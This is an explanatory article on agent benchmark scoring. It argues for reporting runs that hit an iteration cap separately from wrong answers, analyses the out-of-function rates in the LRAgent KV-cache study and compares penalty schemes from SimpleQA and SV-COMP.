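# Reporting out-of-function failures separately from wrong answers in LLM agent benchmarks

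## How an agent run ends and how a benchmark scores it

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks and a grading procedure for measuring how well a large language model (LLM) works when it can use tools. The tasks, which take many steps, include answering a question by searching an encyclopedia, repairing a program, and rebooking a disrupted train journey in a simulated system. The main result is usually accuracy, the share of attempts that the grader accepts. Evaluators allow a fixed number of steps, and some agents use them all before reaching an answer. Most benchmarks mark such an attempt as incorrect, so accuracy doesn't distinguish it from a wrong answer. *LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) calls these attempts "out-of-function" (OOF) and reports their rate beside accuracy.

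### The agent loop

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The AI developer Anthropic calls it a "trial", and other evaluators call it an "episode" or "sample". The harness is the software that conducts the run: it runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and enforces the limits. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is one harness. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents Inspect's version of the most common loop.

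The model receives the task and a list of tools. It writes some reasoning and requests a tool call, such as a shell command or a search. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which writes its next call based on the result. This repeats until the model calls a tool named submit() with its answer. The harness then passes the answer to a grader.

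A model may never call submit(). Models sometimes write that they are about to use a tool and then don't use it. By default, Inspect responds with a message telling the model to carry on, or to submit if it believes it has finished, so the mistake uses up only one step. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 24 synthetic everyday, office and technical tasks, is harsher and ends the run without a reminder when a reply contains text but no tool call.

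### Why evaluators limit the loop

UK AISI's *Setting Limits* gives practical reasons to stop a run from outside. A model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing, a single command can hang forever, and every further call to the model costs money. A budget is any limit on a run, and Inspect offers budgets in clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens and dollars. An iteration cap is a budget that counts agent steps or turns.

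What counts as a step varies. In Inspect, a turn is one generation by the model, but a message limit also counts tool results, so a limit of 30 messages allows roughly half as many turns as a turn limit of 30. *Async-RBench* (2026) caps its main agent at 100 responses and counts each response as one step, however many tool calls it contains. Zhu and colleagues set separate limits of 48 model requests, 64 executed tool calls and 98,304 output tokens per run. *PAST-Bench* (2026), which compares several agent frameworks running the same model, kept each framework's own stopping rule. One had a limit of 50 iterations, another had a limit of 30, and a third had no stated iteration limit, only a timeout of 1,200 seconds.

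The rate of capped runs means little unless the cap is reported with it, and rates from different harnesses are hard to compare. A generous budget may have little effect. In AGIBenchmark, the output-token ceiling ended 23 of the 1,080 runs, and no run ended on a time limit.

### The ways a run can end

In the simplest case the agent submits something readable and the grader accepts it (a correct answer) or rejects it (a wrong answer).

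The agent may instead abstain, stating explicitly that it cannot or will not answer. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop, the agent can end a run by calling done, fail or abstain. Its failure analysis lists abstentions separately from runs in which the agent used up its turns without calling any of the three. By abstaining, the agent tells the user that it has stopped and will not answer, while a run that reaches the turn limit ends only because the harness cuts it off.

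Jeon and colleagues use "out-of-function" (OOF) for runs that reach the iteration cap without an answer. Two similar cases are harder to classify. In the first, the harness detects a loop and stops the run early. *WorldBench* (2026) ends a run after five identical consecutive actions and records it as stuck, separately from runs that reach its 30-step cap. Without the detector, the looping agent would probably have reached the cap, so the detector lowers the OOF rate without changing the number of finished tasks. In the second, an agent exhausts its budget but still answers. When a run in *PowerBench* (2026) hits its tool-call or time limit, the harness disables the tools and prompts the agent for a final answer from the evidence collected so far. Because that answer can be correct, PowerBench records budget exhaustion separately from correctness.

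A run can also end because the harness cannot read the model's output, and this can obscure everything else a benchmark tries to measure. In AGIBenchmark, NVIDIA's small Nemotron 3 Nano model ended 64 of its 72 runs with a text reply and no tool call. In 60 of those 64, the text was a tool call written in a format that the inference server did not parse. The model completed none of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues kept the scores but interpreted them mainly as a sign that the model's format was incompatible with that version of the server. Without a record of how the runs ended, the zero accuracy would have looked like a lack of ability.

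A run can also exceed the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Inspect ends such a run by default. In *LifelongAgentBench*, a benchmark on databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) traced these overflows to excessive interaction and large intermediate outputs.

Last, a run can fail because of the evaluation's own infrastructure, for example through a provider error or a crashed sandbox. Evaluators handle these infrastructure failures differently. AGIBenchmark's rule is to rerun an affected run once with the same random seed, though none of the 1,080 runs needed it. PAST-Bench scores a crashed or timed-out run as zero and does not repeat it. MASEval, another harness, recommends in its *Exception Handling* documentation leaving infrastructure failures out of the score, and by default it excludes timeouts too. Excluding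 timeouts is debatable, because the agent itself may have caused them.

Each run needs exactly one label if the counts of these endings are to add up to the total number of runs. Zhu and colleagues assign one terminal reason per run by a fixed rule. *UniACE* (2026) has an LLM read the log of each failed run and choose one or more of six failure categories. A run that repeated the same steps until it reached the iteration limit could be labeled both a reasoning deficit and an exceeded iteration limit. Both labels may well be accurate, and overlapping labels are fine for diagnosis, but they can't be used to divide the failed runs into shares that sum to 100%.

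### Three measures and an identity

Let N be the number of runs, C the correct runs, W the wrong answers and U the unanswered runs. An unanswered run is any run that ends without a usable answer, whatever the cause. Let O be the out-of-function runs, which are the part of U that ended at the iteration cap. Then:

- accuracy = C / N
- OOF rate = O / N
- accuracy among answered runs = C / (C + W)

Every run is correct, wrong or unanswered, so C + W + U = N. Dividing by N gives the identity

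C/N + W/N + U/N = 1.

Accuracy fixes only the first share. The remainder, 1 − C/N, is wrong answers and unanswered runs in unknown proportion. Anyone who also knows U/N can recover the share of wrong answers by subtraction. The measures also fit together as a product:

accuracy = (1 − U/N) × accuracy among answered runs.

A method can raise its accuracy by answering more often or by being right more often when it answers, and accuracy alone does not show which happened.

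Benchmarks commonly count unanswered runs in the denominator. AGIBenchmark treats an exhausted budget as an observed failure, never as a missing value. When a run hits a limit, Inspect sends whatever output exists to the scorer, which nearly always marks it "incorrect". UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* has a separate label, NOANSWER, for runs in which the model produced nothing to grade, such as an empty reply or a detected refusal. But both labels are worth zero, and both stay in the denominator. Inspect's default averaging step also converts NOANSWER to a plain zero before it computes any metric, so the summary doesn't show the distinction. Inspect does leave out runs in which the scoring itself failed. In UK AISI's example, one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict from a grader model give an accuracy of 1/2.

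The accuracy figure can hide a lot, as an invented example shows. Two agents attempt the same 100 tasks once each, and every unanswered run hits the cap, so O = U.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 38 | 15 |
| Unanswered runs | 2 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 60/100 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
| OOF rate | 2/100 = 2% | 25/100 = 25% |
| Accuracy among answered runs | 60/98 ≈ 61.2% | 60/75 = 80% |

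A leaderboard would show a tie. The developer of agent A should read the 38 wrong answers and look for bad searches, faulty reasoning or a missing check before submission. Raising the cap would barely help, because accuracy would rise only to 62% even if both runs that hit the cap came out right.

The developer of agent B has more to gain from the 25 capped runs. The developer can check their logs to see whether the agent was repeating itself or making slow progress. Loop detection or a better plan could reduce repetition, while a larger step budget or fewer wasted steps could help with slow progress. Accuracy would rise to at most 85%, and only if all 25 runs came out right, which is unlikely. The 80% accuracy among answered runs can't be assumed for these 25 tasks either, since the tasks on which an agent runs out of steps are plausibly harder. For the same reason, the 80% doesn't make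 B the better agent, since an agent that answered only the five easiest tasks, all correctly, would score 100%.

### Submitted answers and final states

The arithmetic depends on being able to tell whether a run gave an answer. This is clear in answer-graded tasks, where the agent must submit a value and the grader compares it with a reference. It is less clear in state-graded tasks, where the agent must change something, such as table rows, files or bookings, and the grader inspects the result.

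If a database task in LifelongAgentBench asks a question, the agent must submit the result, and the harness compares it with the correct one. If the task is to insert, update or delete records, the harness compares a hash of the final database with the expected hash, and the instructions tell the agent that the answer field can contain anything. In the operating-system tasks, a checking script decides whether the agent succeeded, regardless of why the interaction stopped.

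A run can therefore hit the cap and still be correct. One of the patterns of success that Zheng and colleagues list is a run in which the agent never commits an answer but the final database passes. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs pass, 5 of them capped, while another 10 capped runs fail and 30 runs finish with a wrong result. Accuracy is 60%, the share of capped runs is 15% and the share of wrong finishes is 30%. These add up to 105% because the 5 capped runs that pass are counted twice. The evaluator has to either record the verdict and the ending separately, as Zheng and colleagues do, or decide which takes precedence.

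Zheng and colleagues seem to waver on whether an update task fails when the agent never submits a final answer. In one of their example failures, the agent had to give certain security staff a 15% raise. It computed the average wage, found the eligible rows, ran the update and hit the interaction limit while checking its work. They call the operations "logically sound and correct" and attribute the failure to the missing final answer. Under their rule for updates, a correct final table should have passed, so either the update was subtly wrong or the missing answer counted against the agent.

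State grading can also miss inactivity. Some of AGIBenchmark's checks only forbid certain actions, so an agent that does nothing passes them. The Nemotron model that completed no task had a perfect score on these checks in the basic condition. Zhu and colleagues guard against this with a separate check that the goal was reached, and they tested that an agent can't pass it by calling finish immediately.

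An agent can also call finish before the work is done. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle long patient-advocacy cases with up to 150 actions, 1,053 runs were incomplete. In 744 of them, the agent had called finish with required work still open, and only 219 had reached the action limit. Raising the limit might help some of the 219, but it would probably not help the 744, which are left out if we count only runs that reached the limit.

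## The LRAgent study: defining and measuring the out-of-function rate

Jeon and colleagues at Seoul National University presented LRAgent at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as a way to save memory when running several cooperating LLM agents on one graphics card. They counted out-of-function (OOF) runs as a side check.

The memory problem comes from the KV cache. For every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads, a language model computes a "key" and a "value" at each layer. It stores these so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word, and the cache grows with the text. In the study, a planning agent, an acting agent and a reflecting agent take turns on a question. All three use the same 8-billion-parameter model, each with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for its role. They read the same growing record of the run, but normally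 each builds its own cache of it. Jeon and colleagues found that the part of the cached values that comes from the common model is nearly identical across agents, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for one model and 0.95 for the other (1 would be a perfect match). The adapters' contributions are small and almost unrelated (0.05 and 0.02). The researchers therefore split the cache into a base part, which the agents can share, and a small adapter part.

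They compared five methods:

- Non-Shared: every agent keeps its own full cache. This is the baseline.
- FullShared: all agents use one cache, whichever agent wrote each part of it.
- DroidSpeak, an earlier system from another group: the agents share a cache but recompute about a third of the layers, chosen because accuracy depends on them most.
- BaseShared: the agents share the base part, and each keeps its own adapter part.
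- BaseLRShared: the agents share both parts, and each applies the last step of its own adapter when it reads them.

BaseShared and BaseLRShared are the new methods. They cut total memory use on one of the models from 39.8 GB to about 24 GB at a length of about 66,000 tokens. With any sharing, though, an agent works partly from numbers that a differently trained agent produced. These differ slightly from the numbers it would have produced itself, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the differences from sharing the full cache accumulate as the agents take turns. They therefore had to check whether the agents still answered questions as well as before.

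### The loop and its cap

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AutoAct*, introduced the division into three roles that the study follows. One of their sample questions asks for the New York neighborhood of the hotel where Arno Schmidt was executive chef from 1969 to 1979. The agents must first find the hotel and then its location. A run on such a question in LRAgent goes like this:

1. The plan agent writes down its reasoning, for example that it needs to find out where Schmidt worked.
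2. The plan agent runs a second time and picks a tool. It can choose a web search, a Wikipedia lookup or Finish, and for questions with a picture it can also request a caption.
3. The action agent writes the input for that tool, such as the search terms. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. This plan-plan-action cycle repeats until the plan agent picks Finish. The action agent then writes the answer itself as the input to Finish.
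5. The reflect agent reads the record and gives its verdict in two steps. If it accepts the answer, the run ends. If it finds the evidence insufficient, it overrides the Finish and hands control back to the plan agent.

A typical run takes 17 steps. Four cycles fetch information, a fifth calls Finish, and the reflect agent adds two final steps. The five cycles fit the older results of Qiao and colleagues, whose agents averaged 4.6 to 5.0 planning rounds, excluding reflection, on similar questions.

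The harness stops a run after 45 "agent iterations". Jeon and colleagues use "iteration" to mean an agent's turn in the loop, a whole run ("each iteration consists of 17 steps") and a repetition of the test. The cap probably counts single agent steps, which would allow about 2.6 times the length of a typical run, or 15 plan-plan-action cycles with no reflection. If it counted cycles instead, it would allow nine times the typical number, and reaching it would indicate a much more serious failure.

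The agents can search, look things up or finish, but they have no tool for giving up. When they can't answer a question, the run has to end in a guess or at the cap, unless the action agent happens to write something like "unknown" as its answer. Their training probably didn't help, because Jeon and colleagues used run records that Qiao and colleagues had released and kept only the runs with an exactly correct answer. The agents therefore very likely saw no example of abandoning an unsuccessful search.

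### Rejected answers inside capped runs

Because the reflect agent can reject a Finish, a run may reach the cap with an answer already in its record. Suppose the action agent proposes the right answer, "Manhattan", at step 15 and the reflect agent rejects it at step 17. If the plan agent uses the remaining 28 steps for further searches, the run ends at the cap.

Jeon and colleagues don't say whether such a run counts as OOF. It probably does, because they describe the reflect agent as deciding whether to end with a final answer or continue, which makes a rejected answer only a draft. The OOF rate would then combine runs in which the agents never proposed an answer with runs in which they proposed one and rejected it. A developer would fix the first problem by looking at the searches and the planning. If the agents are rejecting their answers, the developer would instead look at how strict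 the reflect agent is, or have the harness return the latest draft when the steps run out, which would require no further model calls. If the grader accepted that draft, these runs would no longer count as OOF.

How often this happens is unknown. Qiao and colleagues found that untrained models are overconfident when they check their own answers, and tend to notice errors only when the formatting is plainly wrong or the planning is very repetitive. If the trained reflect agents behave similarly, rejections would be rare overall but concentrated in repetitive runs, which are also the most likely to reach the cap. Qiao and colleagues also found that some extra rounds of checking confirmed an answer, while others lengthened the record until the agent drifted away from the original question.

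### Questions, repetitions and scoring

The tests use questions from HotpotQA and ScienceQA. HotpotQA questions, like the one about the chef, require facts from more than one place, and the answer is usually a name, a short phrase or yes/no. The tests include 300 of them, 100 each at the easy, medium and hard levels. ScienceQA has multiple-choice school science questions, some with pictures, which the agents read as captions. The tests include 360 of these, 120 each from grades 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12.

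Each method answered every question 20 times with each of two models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. That makes 6,000 HotpotQA runs and 7,200 ScienceQA runs per method and model.

Qiao and colleagues gave partial credit on HotpotQA for answers that overlapped with the correct one, but Jeon and colleagues report "accuracy" and seem to have dropped partial credit. Each difficulty level has 2,000 runs, so one run changes a rate by 0.05 percentage points. All 30 of the HotpotQA accuracies they report by level are multiples of 0.05, which would hardly ever happen with partial credit. The OOF rates are also multiples of 0.05, which confirms that their denominator is all runs, not just the failed ones.

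The 20 repetitions all use the same random seed, so their results vary only through things like changes in what the search tools return. Jeon and colleagues report standard deviations in average accuracy of 0.16 to 0.32 points on HotpotQA, where one question is worth 0.33 points. If these are deviations between repetitions, each method got almost the same number of questions right every time, and the 6,000 runs provide little more information than 300 would. They report no standard deviations for the OOF rate.

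### The definition and the reasons for it

In their appendix, Jeon and colleagues define an OOF run as one that reaches the iteration limit without an answer. They give 45 only as an example of the limit, so the definition can be used with any cap. In the main text, they describe OOF incidents more loosely, as cases where the system fails to produce an answer. That description would also cover crashes and unreadable replies, which the appendix definition does not. They don't count these endings separately.

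Jeon and colleagues report the rate beside accuracy because, for a user, getting no answer can be a different kind of failure from getting a wrong one, and may be a more severe one. The claim about severity is debatable. A user who gets no answer has waited through an unusually long run and has no lead to follow up, but at least knows that the system failed. A user who is told the wrong neighborhood may believe it. Which is worse depends on what the answer is for, and the study includes no evidence from users. Reporting the two separately is useful either way, since anyone who weighs them differently needs both numbers.

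### Accuracy and OOF rates

The table gives the averages over the three levels of each question set, in percent.

| Model and method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA OOF rate | ScienceQA accuracy | ScienceQA OOF rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Non-Shared | 38.88 | 1.65 | 69.31 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA, FullShared | 36.40 | 2.45 | 65.22 | 1.10 |
| LLaMA, DroidSpeak | 36.77 | 3.45 | 67.49 | 1.19 |
| LLaMA, BaseShared | 38.60 | 1.83 | 69.24 | 0.72 |
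| LLaMA, BaseLRShared | 37.92 | 1.77 | 69.13 | 1.01 |
| Ministral, Non-Shared | 35.93 | 4.95 | 68.75 | 0.46 |
| Ministral, FullShared | 32.78 | 8.58 | 63.47 | 4.01 |
| Ministral, DroidSpeak | 34.48 | 8.25 | 66.13 | 2.43 |
| Ministral, BaseShared | 35.85 | 7.43 | 68.08 | 2.64 |
| Ministral, BaseLRShared | 35.32 | 6.20 | 67.32 | 2.29 |

The first of Jeon and colleagues' two conclusions is that methods with lower accuracy generally have higher OOF rates. Non-Shared fits this pattern, with the highest accuracy and the lowest OOF rate for both models on both question sets. Part of the relationship is built in, because every OOF run is also incorrect. There are exceptions. FullShared always has the lowest accuracy, but with LLaMA, DroidSpeak reaches the cap most often. With Ministral on HotpotQA, BaseShared is slightly more accurate than BaseLRShared but has a higher OOF rate (7.43% against 6.20%).

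Their second conclusion is that their own two methods have lower OOF rates than the other sharing methods in most cases, except with Ministral on ScienceQA. The averages support a slightly stronger claim, because even in that case BaseLRShared has the lowest rate of the four sharing methods. Of their two methods, only BaseShared does worse than DroidSpeak there, by 0.21 points. The results by level are less favorable to their methods. With LLaMA on ScienceQA grades 5–8, the rate is 1.29% for DroidSpeak, 1.83% for BaseShared and 2.50% for BaseLRShared. With Ministral on the hard HotpotQA questions, it is 8.20% for DroidSpeak and 9.50% for BaseShared.

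Some of these differences are too small to rely on. For LLaMA on HotpotQA, Non-Shared and BaseShared differ by 0.18 points, or 11 runs in 6,000. Since the repetitions are so alike, those 11 runs could come from a single question that hit the cap in about half of its repetitions. Even some accuracy gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, although Jeon and colleagues call their accuracy comparisons reliable because the gaps between methods exceed them. On ScienceQA with LLaMA, the accuracies of Non-Shared and BaseShared differ by 0.07 points, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.26. The larger OOF gaps are more reliable, such as the rise from 4.95% to 8.58% when Ministral's agents share everything on HotpotQA.

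The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of method. Under Non-Shared, where nothing interferes with the cache, Ministral reaches the cap on HotpotQA three times as often as LLaMA, though its accuracy is only three points lower. OOF rates are lower on ScienceQA than on HotpotQA for every method and both models, perhaps because an agent can always pick from a short list of options but has little to write on HotpotQA if it hasn't found the answer. Rates at individual levels range from zero, for LLaMA with Non-Shared on ScienceQA grades 1–4, to 10.95%, for Ministral with FullShared on hard HotpotQA questions.

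Both models are small, and capable agents may fail in quite different proportions, so these percentages shouldn't be carried over to them.

### Run length and waiting time

Jeon and colleagues also measured the length and duration of the HotpotQA runs. Average length might serve as a proxy for the OOF rate, since runs that reach the cap are long and most harnesses already log tokens. In the next table, "tokens" is the average total length of the record, and "seconds" is the average time per run, including searches and the processing of their results.

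| Method | LLaMA OOF rate | LLaMA tokens | LLaMA seconds | Ministral OOF rate | Ministral tokens | Ministral seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Shared | 1.65% | 1,093 | 12.28 | 4.95% | 1,098 | 14.18 |
| FullShared | 2.45% | 1,514 | 17.69 | 8.58% | 1,417 | 13.83 |
| DroidSpeak | 3.45% | 1,155 | 12.08 | 8.25% | 1,372 | 13.46 |
| BaseShared | 1.83% | 1,038 | 12.23 | 7.43% | 1,162 | 13.41 |
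| BaseLRShared | 1.77% | 1,228 | 11.96 | 6.20% | 1,412 | 12.72 |

The LRAgent paper attributes the differences to the quality of the agents' output. When sharing degrades that output, the agents tend to reason again and search for more, which makes the record longer and the run slower. With FullShared on LLaMA, for example, each step takes little compute because the agents recompute nothing, yet the average run takes 44% longer than with Non-Shared.

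DroidSpeak with LLaMA fits this account less well. It has the highest OOF rate of the five methods, about twice that of Non-Shared, but its average record is only 6% longer than Non-Shared's and its runs are slightly faster. FullShared has much longer runs than DroidSpeak, but fewer of them reach the cap. With Ministral, BaseShared's records are also only 6% longer than Non-Shared's, but its OOF rate is about 50% higher.

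Average run length mostly reflects the runs that finish, so an evaluator has to count the runs that don't. If a capped run takes roughly 45 steps and an ordinary one 17, an OOF rate that is 1.8 points higher adds only 0.018 × 28, or about half a step, to the average run. Slightly shorter ordinary runs would cancel out this 3% increase. FullShared's records are 39% longer, which its few extra capped runs can't explain, so its ordinary runs must have become longer too.

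LRAgent's main speed results leave out capped runs. To compare the caching methods on equal terms, Jeon and colleagues fed each one the same artificial run of 17 steps and varied only the amount of retrieved text. On this fixed run, BaseLRShared processed up to 2.46 times as many tokens per second as Non-Shared. This is a fair way to test a cache, but it doesn't penalize a method that causes more runs to reach the cap. On the real HotpotQA questions, BaseLRShared was still the fastest, but it was only 3% faster than Non-Shared with LLaMA and 10% faster with Ministral. The retrieved texts there were short, so the cache could save less time, and searching took up more than half of the total time.

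### Where the rate appears, and who has used it since

The OOF rates are in an appendix. The main text mentions them in one sentence, together with two other supplementary analyses, and the abstract covers only accuracy, speed and memory. Jeon and colleagues' conference slides show the accuracy results without the OOF rates. In their plain-language summary, they promise savings "without sacrificing answer quality" and don't mention unanswered questions.

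The term doesn't seem to have spread. Later papers cite LRAgent for its caching. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of ways for agents to exchange internal data instead of text, credits it with large memory savings and lists one limitation, that it only suits agents built from adapters on a common model. *QKVShare* (2026), which compresses caches so agents on phones and similar devices can pass them on, describes in one sentence how LRAgent splits the cache. Neither description mentions the OOF rate.

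## What LRAgent's accuracy and out-of-function tables show together

Jeon and colleagues publish accuracy and OOF rates but not the share of wrong answers, which can be found by subtracting both rates from 100%. Their percentages also convert exactly into numbers of runs, out of 6,000 for each combination of method and model on HotpotQA. In the next table, the wrong answers and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures and don't appear in the paper. "Wrong" means neither correct nor OOF, so it would also include any crashed runs or unreadable replies.

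| Model and method | Correct runs | Wrong answers | OOF runs | Wrong answers, share of all runs | Accuracy among answered runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Non-Shared | 2,333 | 3,568 | 99 | 59.47% | 39.54% |
| LLaMA, FullShared | 2,184 | 3,669 | 147 | 61.15% | 37.31% |
| LLaMA, DroidSpeak | 2,206 | 3,587 | 207 | 59.78% | 38.08% |
| LLaMA, BaseShared | 2,316 | 3,574 | 110 | 59.57% | 39.32% |
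| LLaMA, BaseLRShared | 2,275 | 3,619 | 106 | 60.32% | 38.60% |
| Ministral, Non-Shared | 2,156 | 3,547 | 297 | 59.12% | 37.80% |
| Ministral, FullShared | 1,967 | 3,518 | 515 | 58.63% | 35.86% |
| Ministral, DroidSpeak | 2,069 | 3,436 | 495 | 57.27% | 37.58% |
| Ministral, BaseShared | 2,151 | 3,403 | 446 | 56.72% | 38.73% |
| Ministral, BaseLRShared | 2,119 | 3,509 | 372 | 58.48% | 37.65% |

### Where the correct answers went

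With LLaMA, FullShared and DroidSpeak have almost the same accuracy, 36.40% and 36.77%. Compared with Non-Shared, FullShared has 149 fewer correct runs, with 101 more wrong answers (1.68 percentage points) and 48 more OOF runs (0.80 points). DroidSpeak has 127 fewer correct runs, with 19 more wrong answers (0.32 points) and 108 more OOF runs (1.80 points). OOF runs, which end without an answer, therefore account for about a third of FullShared's loss and 85% of DroidSpeak's.

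These are net changes, so they don't show that 108 particular runs went from a correct answer to the cap. One question can move from correct to wrong while another moves from wrong to capped.

DroidSpeak recomputes only the layers that matter most for accuracy, which may contribute to its high out-of-function rate. Accuracy stays the same when a wrong answer becomes a run that hits the cap, so if reusing a layer had that effect, the layer would have seemed safe to share.

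With Ministral, all four sharing methods have fewer wrong answers than Non-Shared. Even FullShared, which has 189 fewer correct runs, has 29 fewer wrong answers, but it has 218 more OOF runs. BaseShared has 5 fewer correct runs (0.08 points), 144 fewer wrong answers (2.40 points) and 149 more OOF runs, which raise its OOF rate from 4.95% to 7.43%. On the hard questions, BaseShared is slightly more accurate than Non-Shared (29.00% against 28.75%), although 74 more of its 2,000 runs ended without an answer. The pattern is similar on ScienceQA, where BaseShared has 48 fewer correct runs, 109 fewer wrong answers and 157 more OOF runs out of 7,200.

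BaseShared probably harms Ministral on HotpotQA, even though the accuracy table alone shows no loss and its accuracy among answered runs, 38.73%, is the highest of the five. The agents may be hitting the cap on questions that they would otherwise have got wrong, which would remove wrong answers without improving any of the remaining answers.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found something like the reverse. They gave coding agents scientific tasks with time limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes. With their small and medium models, a longer limit raised the share of runs that finished but lowered the average score of the finished runs. They suggest that extra time may mainly let an agent continue an unproductive approach until it submits something. If so, an agent that works more slowly under a fixed limit would submit fewer such answers, and its finished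 runs would have a higher average score.

### A score with two penalties

Whether BaseShared is worse than Non-Shared for Ministral depends on how bad a missing answer is compared with a wrong one. Suppose a correct run earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ and an OOF run costs μ. With C correct runs, W wrong answers and O OOF runs out of N,

score = (C − λW − μO) / N.

For Ministral on HotpotQA, BaseShared's score minus Non-Shared's is, in points per 100 runs,

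−0.08 + 2.40λ − 2.48μ.

| λ (wrong answer) | μ (OOF run) | Non-Shared | BaseShared | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35.93 | 35.85 | Non-Shared, by 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 30.98 | 28.42 | Non-Shared, by 2.57 |
| 1 | 0 | −23.18 | −20.87 | BaseShared, by 2.32 |
| 1 | 1 | −28.13 | −28.30 | Non-Shared, by 0.17 |
| 1 | 2 | −33.08 | −35.73 | Non-Shared, by 2.65 |

The two penalties reduce to one number for the purpose of ranking. Replacing W with N − C − O gives

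score = [(1 + λ)C + (λ − μ)O] / N − λ.

The last term is the same for every method, so the ranking depends only on C + vO, where v = (λ − μ) / (1 + λ). Here v is the value of a missing answer on a scale where a wrong answer is worth 0 and a correct one is worth 1. If the penalties are equal, v is zero and the methods are ranked by accuracy. If a missing answer is worse than a wrong one, v is negative.

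BaseShared beats Non-Shared when v is above about 0.03 (149v > 5). That threshold is so close to zero that the choice depends mainly on which failure is worse. For LLaMA, the choice between FullShared and DroidSpeak depends much less on the weights. DroidSpeak has 22 more correct runs and 60 more OOF runs, so FullShared wins only if v is below −0.37. With λ = 1, the penalty for an OOF run would have to be more than 1.73 points.

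### Is no answer worse than a wrong one?

Jeon and colleagues suggest that a missing answer may be a more severe failure than a wrong one. This is most convincing when another program needs the answer for its next step, because an empty result can stop everything that follows.

A person who sees that an answer is missing can ask again, use another tool or pass the question to someone else. They get no such warning when an answer is wrong, and with Ministral under Non-Shared about 62 of every 100 answers were wrong.

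Whether a wrong answer is worse than an out-of-function failure depends largely on how easily the user can check the answer. A programmer who receives a faulty patch can run the tests, and the patch may still be a useful start. Someone who asks which neighborhood a hotel is in would usually have to repeat the search to catch a mistake. For questions like those in HotpotQA, wrong answers therefore seem worse.

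Several evaluators penalize wrong answers more than missing ones. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions whose answers are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They suggest a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for an incorrect answer. With their example of p = 9, a model must get more than 90% of its attempted answers right to score above zero, and none of the models they tested did.

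Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain what such a penalty does to a model's incentives. Under plain right-or-wrong grading, a model never gains by saying "I don't know", since a guess has some chance of earning the point. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

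p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Some school and university entrance exams have used the same kind of penalty, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini gave correct answers to 24% of the questions, wrong answers to 75% and no specific answer to 1%. The figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini were 22%, 26% and 52%. o4-mini is 2 points ahead on accuracy. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, o4-mini is 47 points behind, with −51 to gpt-5-thinking-mini's −4.

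Other papers subtract a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. The penalty is one point in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, and four points in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from a collection of documents.

For runs that exceed a budget, the closest precedent is the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). Its entrants, called verifiers, are programs that check whether another program has a required property. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives the scoring rules. A correct proof that the property holds earns 2 points, and a correctly reported violation earns 1. A wrong proof loses 32 points, and a false alarm loses 16. Every other outcome scores zero. Each verifier has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* for an earlier edition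 counts a timeout, a crash or running out of memory as "unknown", the same result as when a verifier reports that it can't decide.

Answering is better than not answering when the probability of being right is above the threshold in the last column of the next table. This threshold equals v when a missing answer carries no penalty.

| Scheme | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
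| *AA-Omniscience* | +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | +1 | −4 | 0 | 80% |
| Wei and colleagues, with p = 9 | +1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| SV-COMP, reported violation | +1 | −16 | 0 | 94% |
| SV-COMP, proof | +2 | −32 | 0 | 94% |

These penalties are conventions, and none is based on measured harm to users. Wei and colleagues call the choice of p somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical because harm varies by problem, application and user group. Still, evaluators with quite different purposes rank the two failures in the same order, opposite to the one Jeon and colleagues suggest.

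### Why a capped run isn't an abstention

Applying these penalties directly to the Ministral runs, with λ = 9 and μ = 0, puts Non-Shared last of the five methods, behind even FullShared, although it has the highest accuracy and the fewest OOF runs. An agent that used up all 45 steps on every question would score zero and beat all five. It would also beat them with λ = 1, because every method gives more wrong answers than correct ones.

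However, most of these schemes give the zero to a system that chooses not to answer. When a model abstains because it is only 60% sure, the user learns something about its confidence. A run that hits the cap provides little evidence about confidence, because the agents may have been close to an answer, or may even have proposed the right one and rejected it. An agent can also abstain after three steps, when further searching looks pointless, while a capped run always uses the whole budget.

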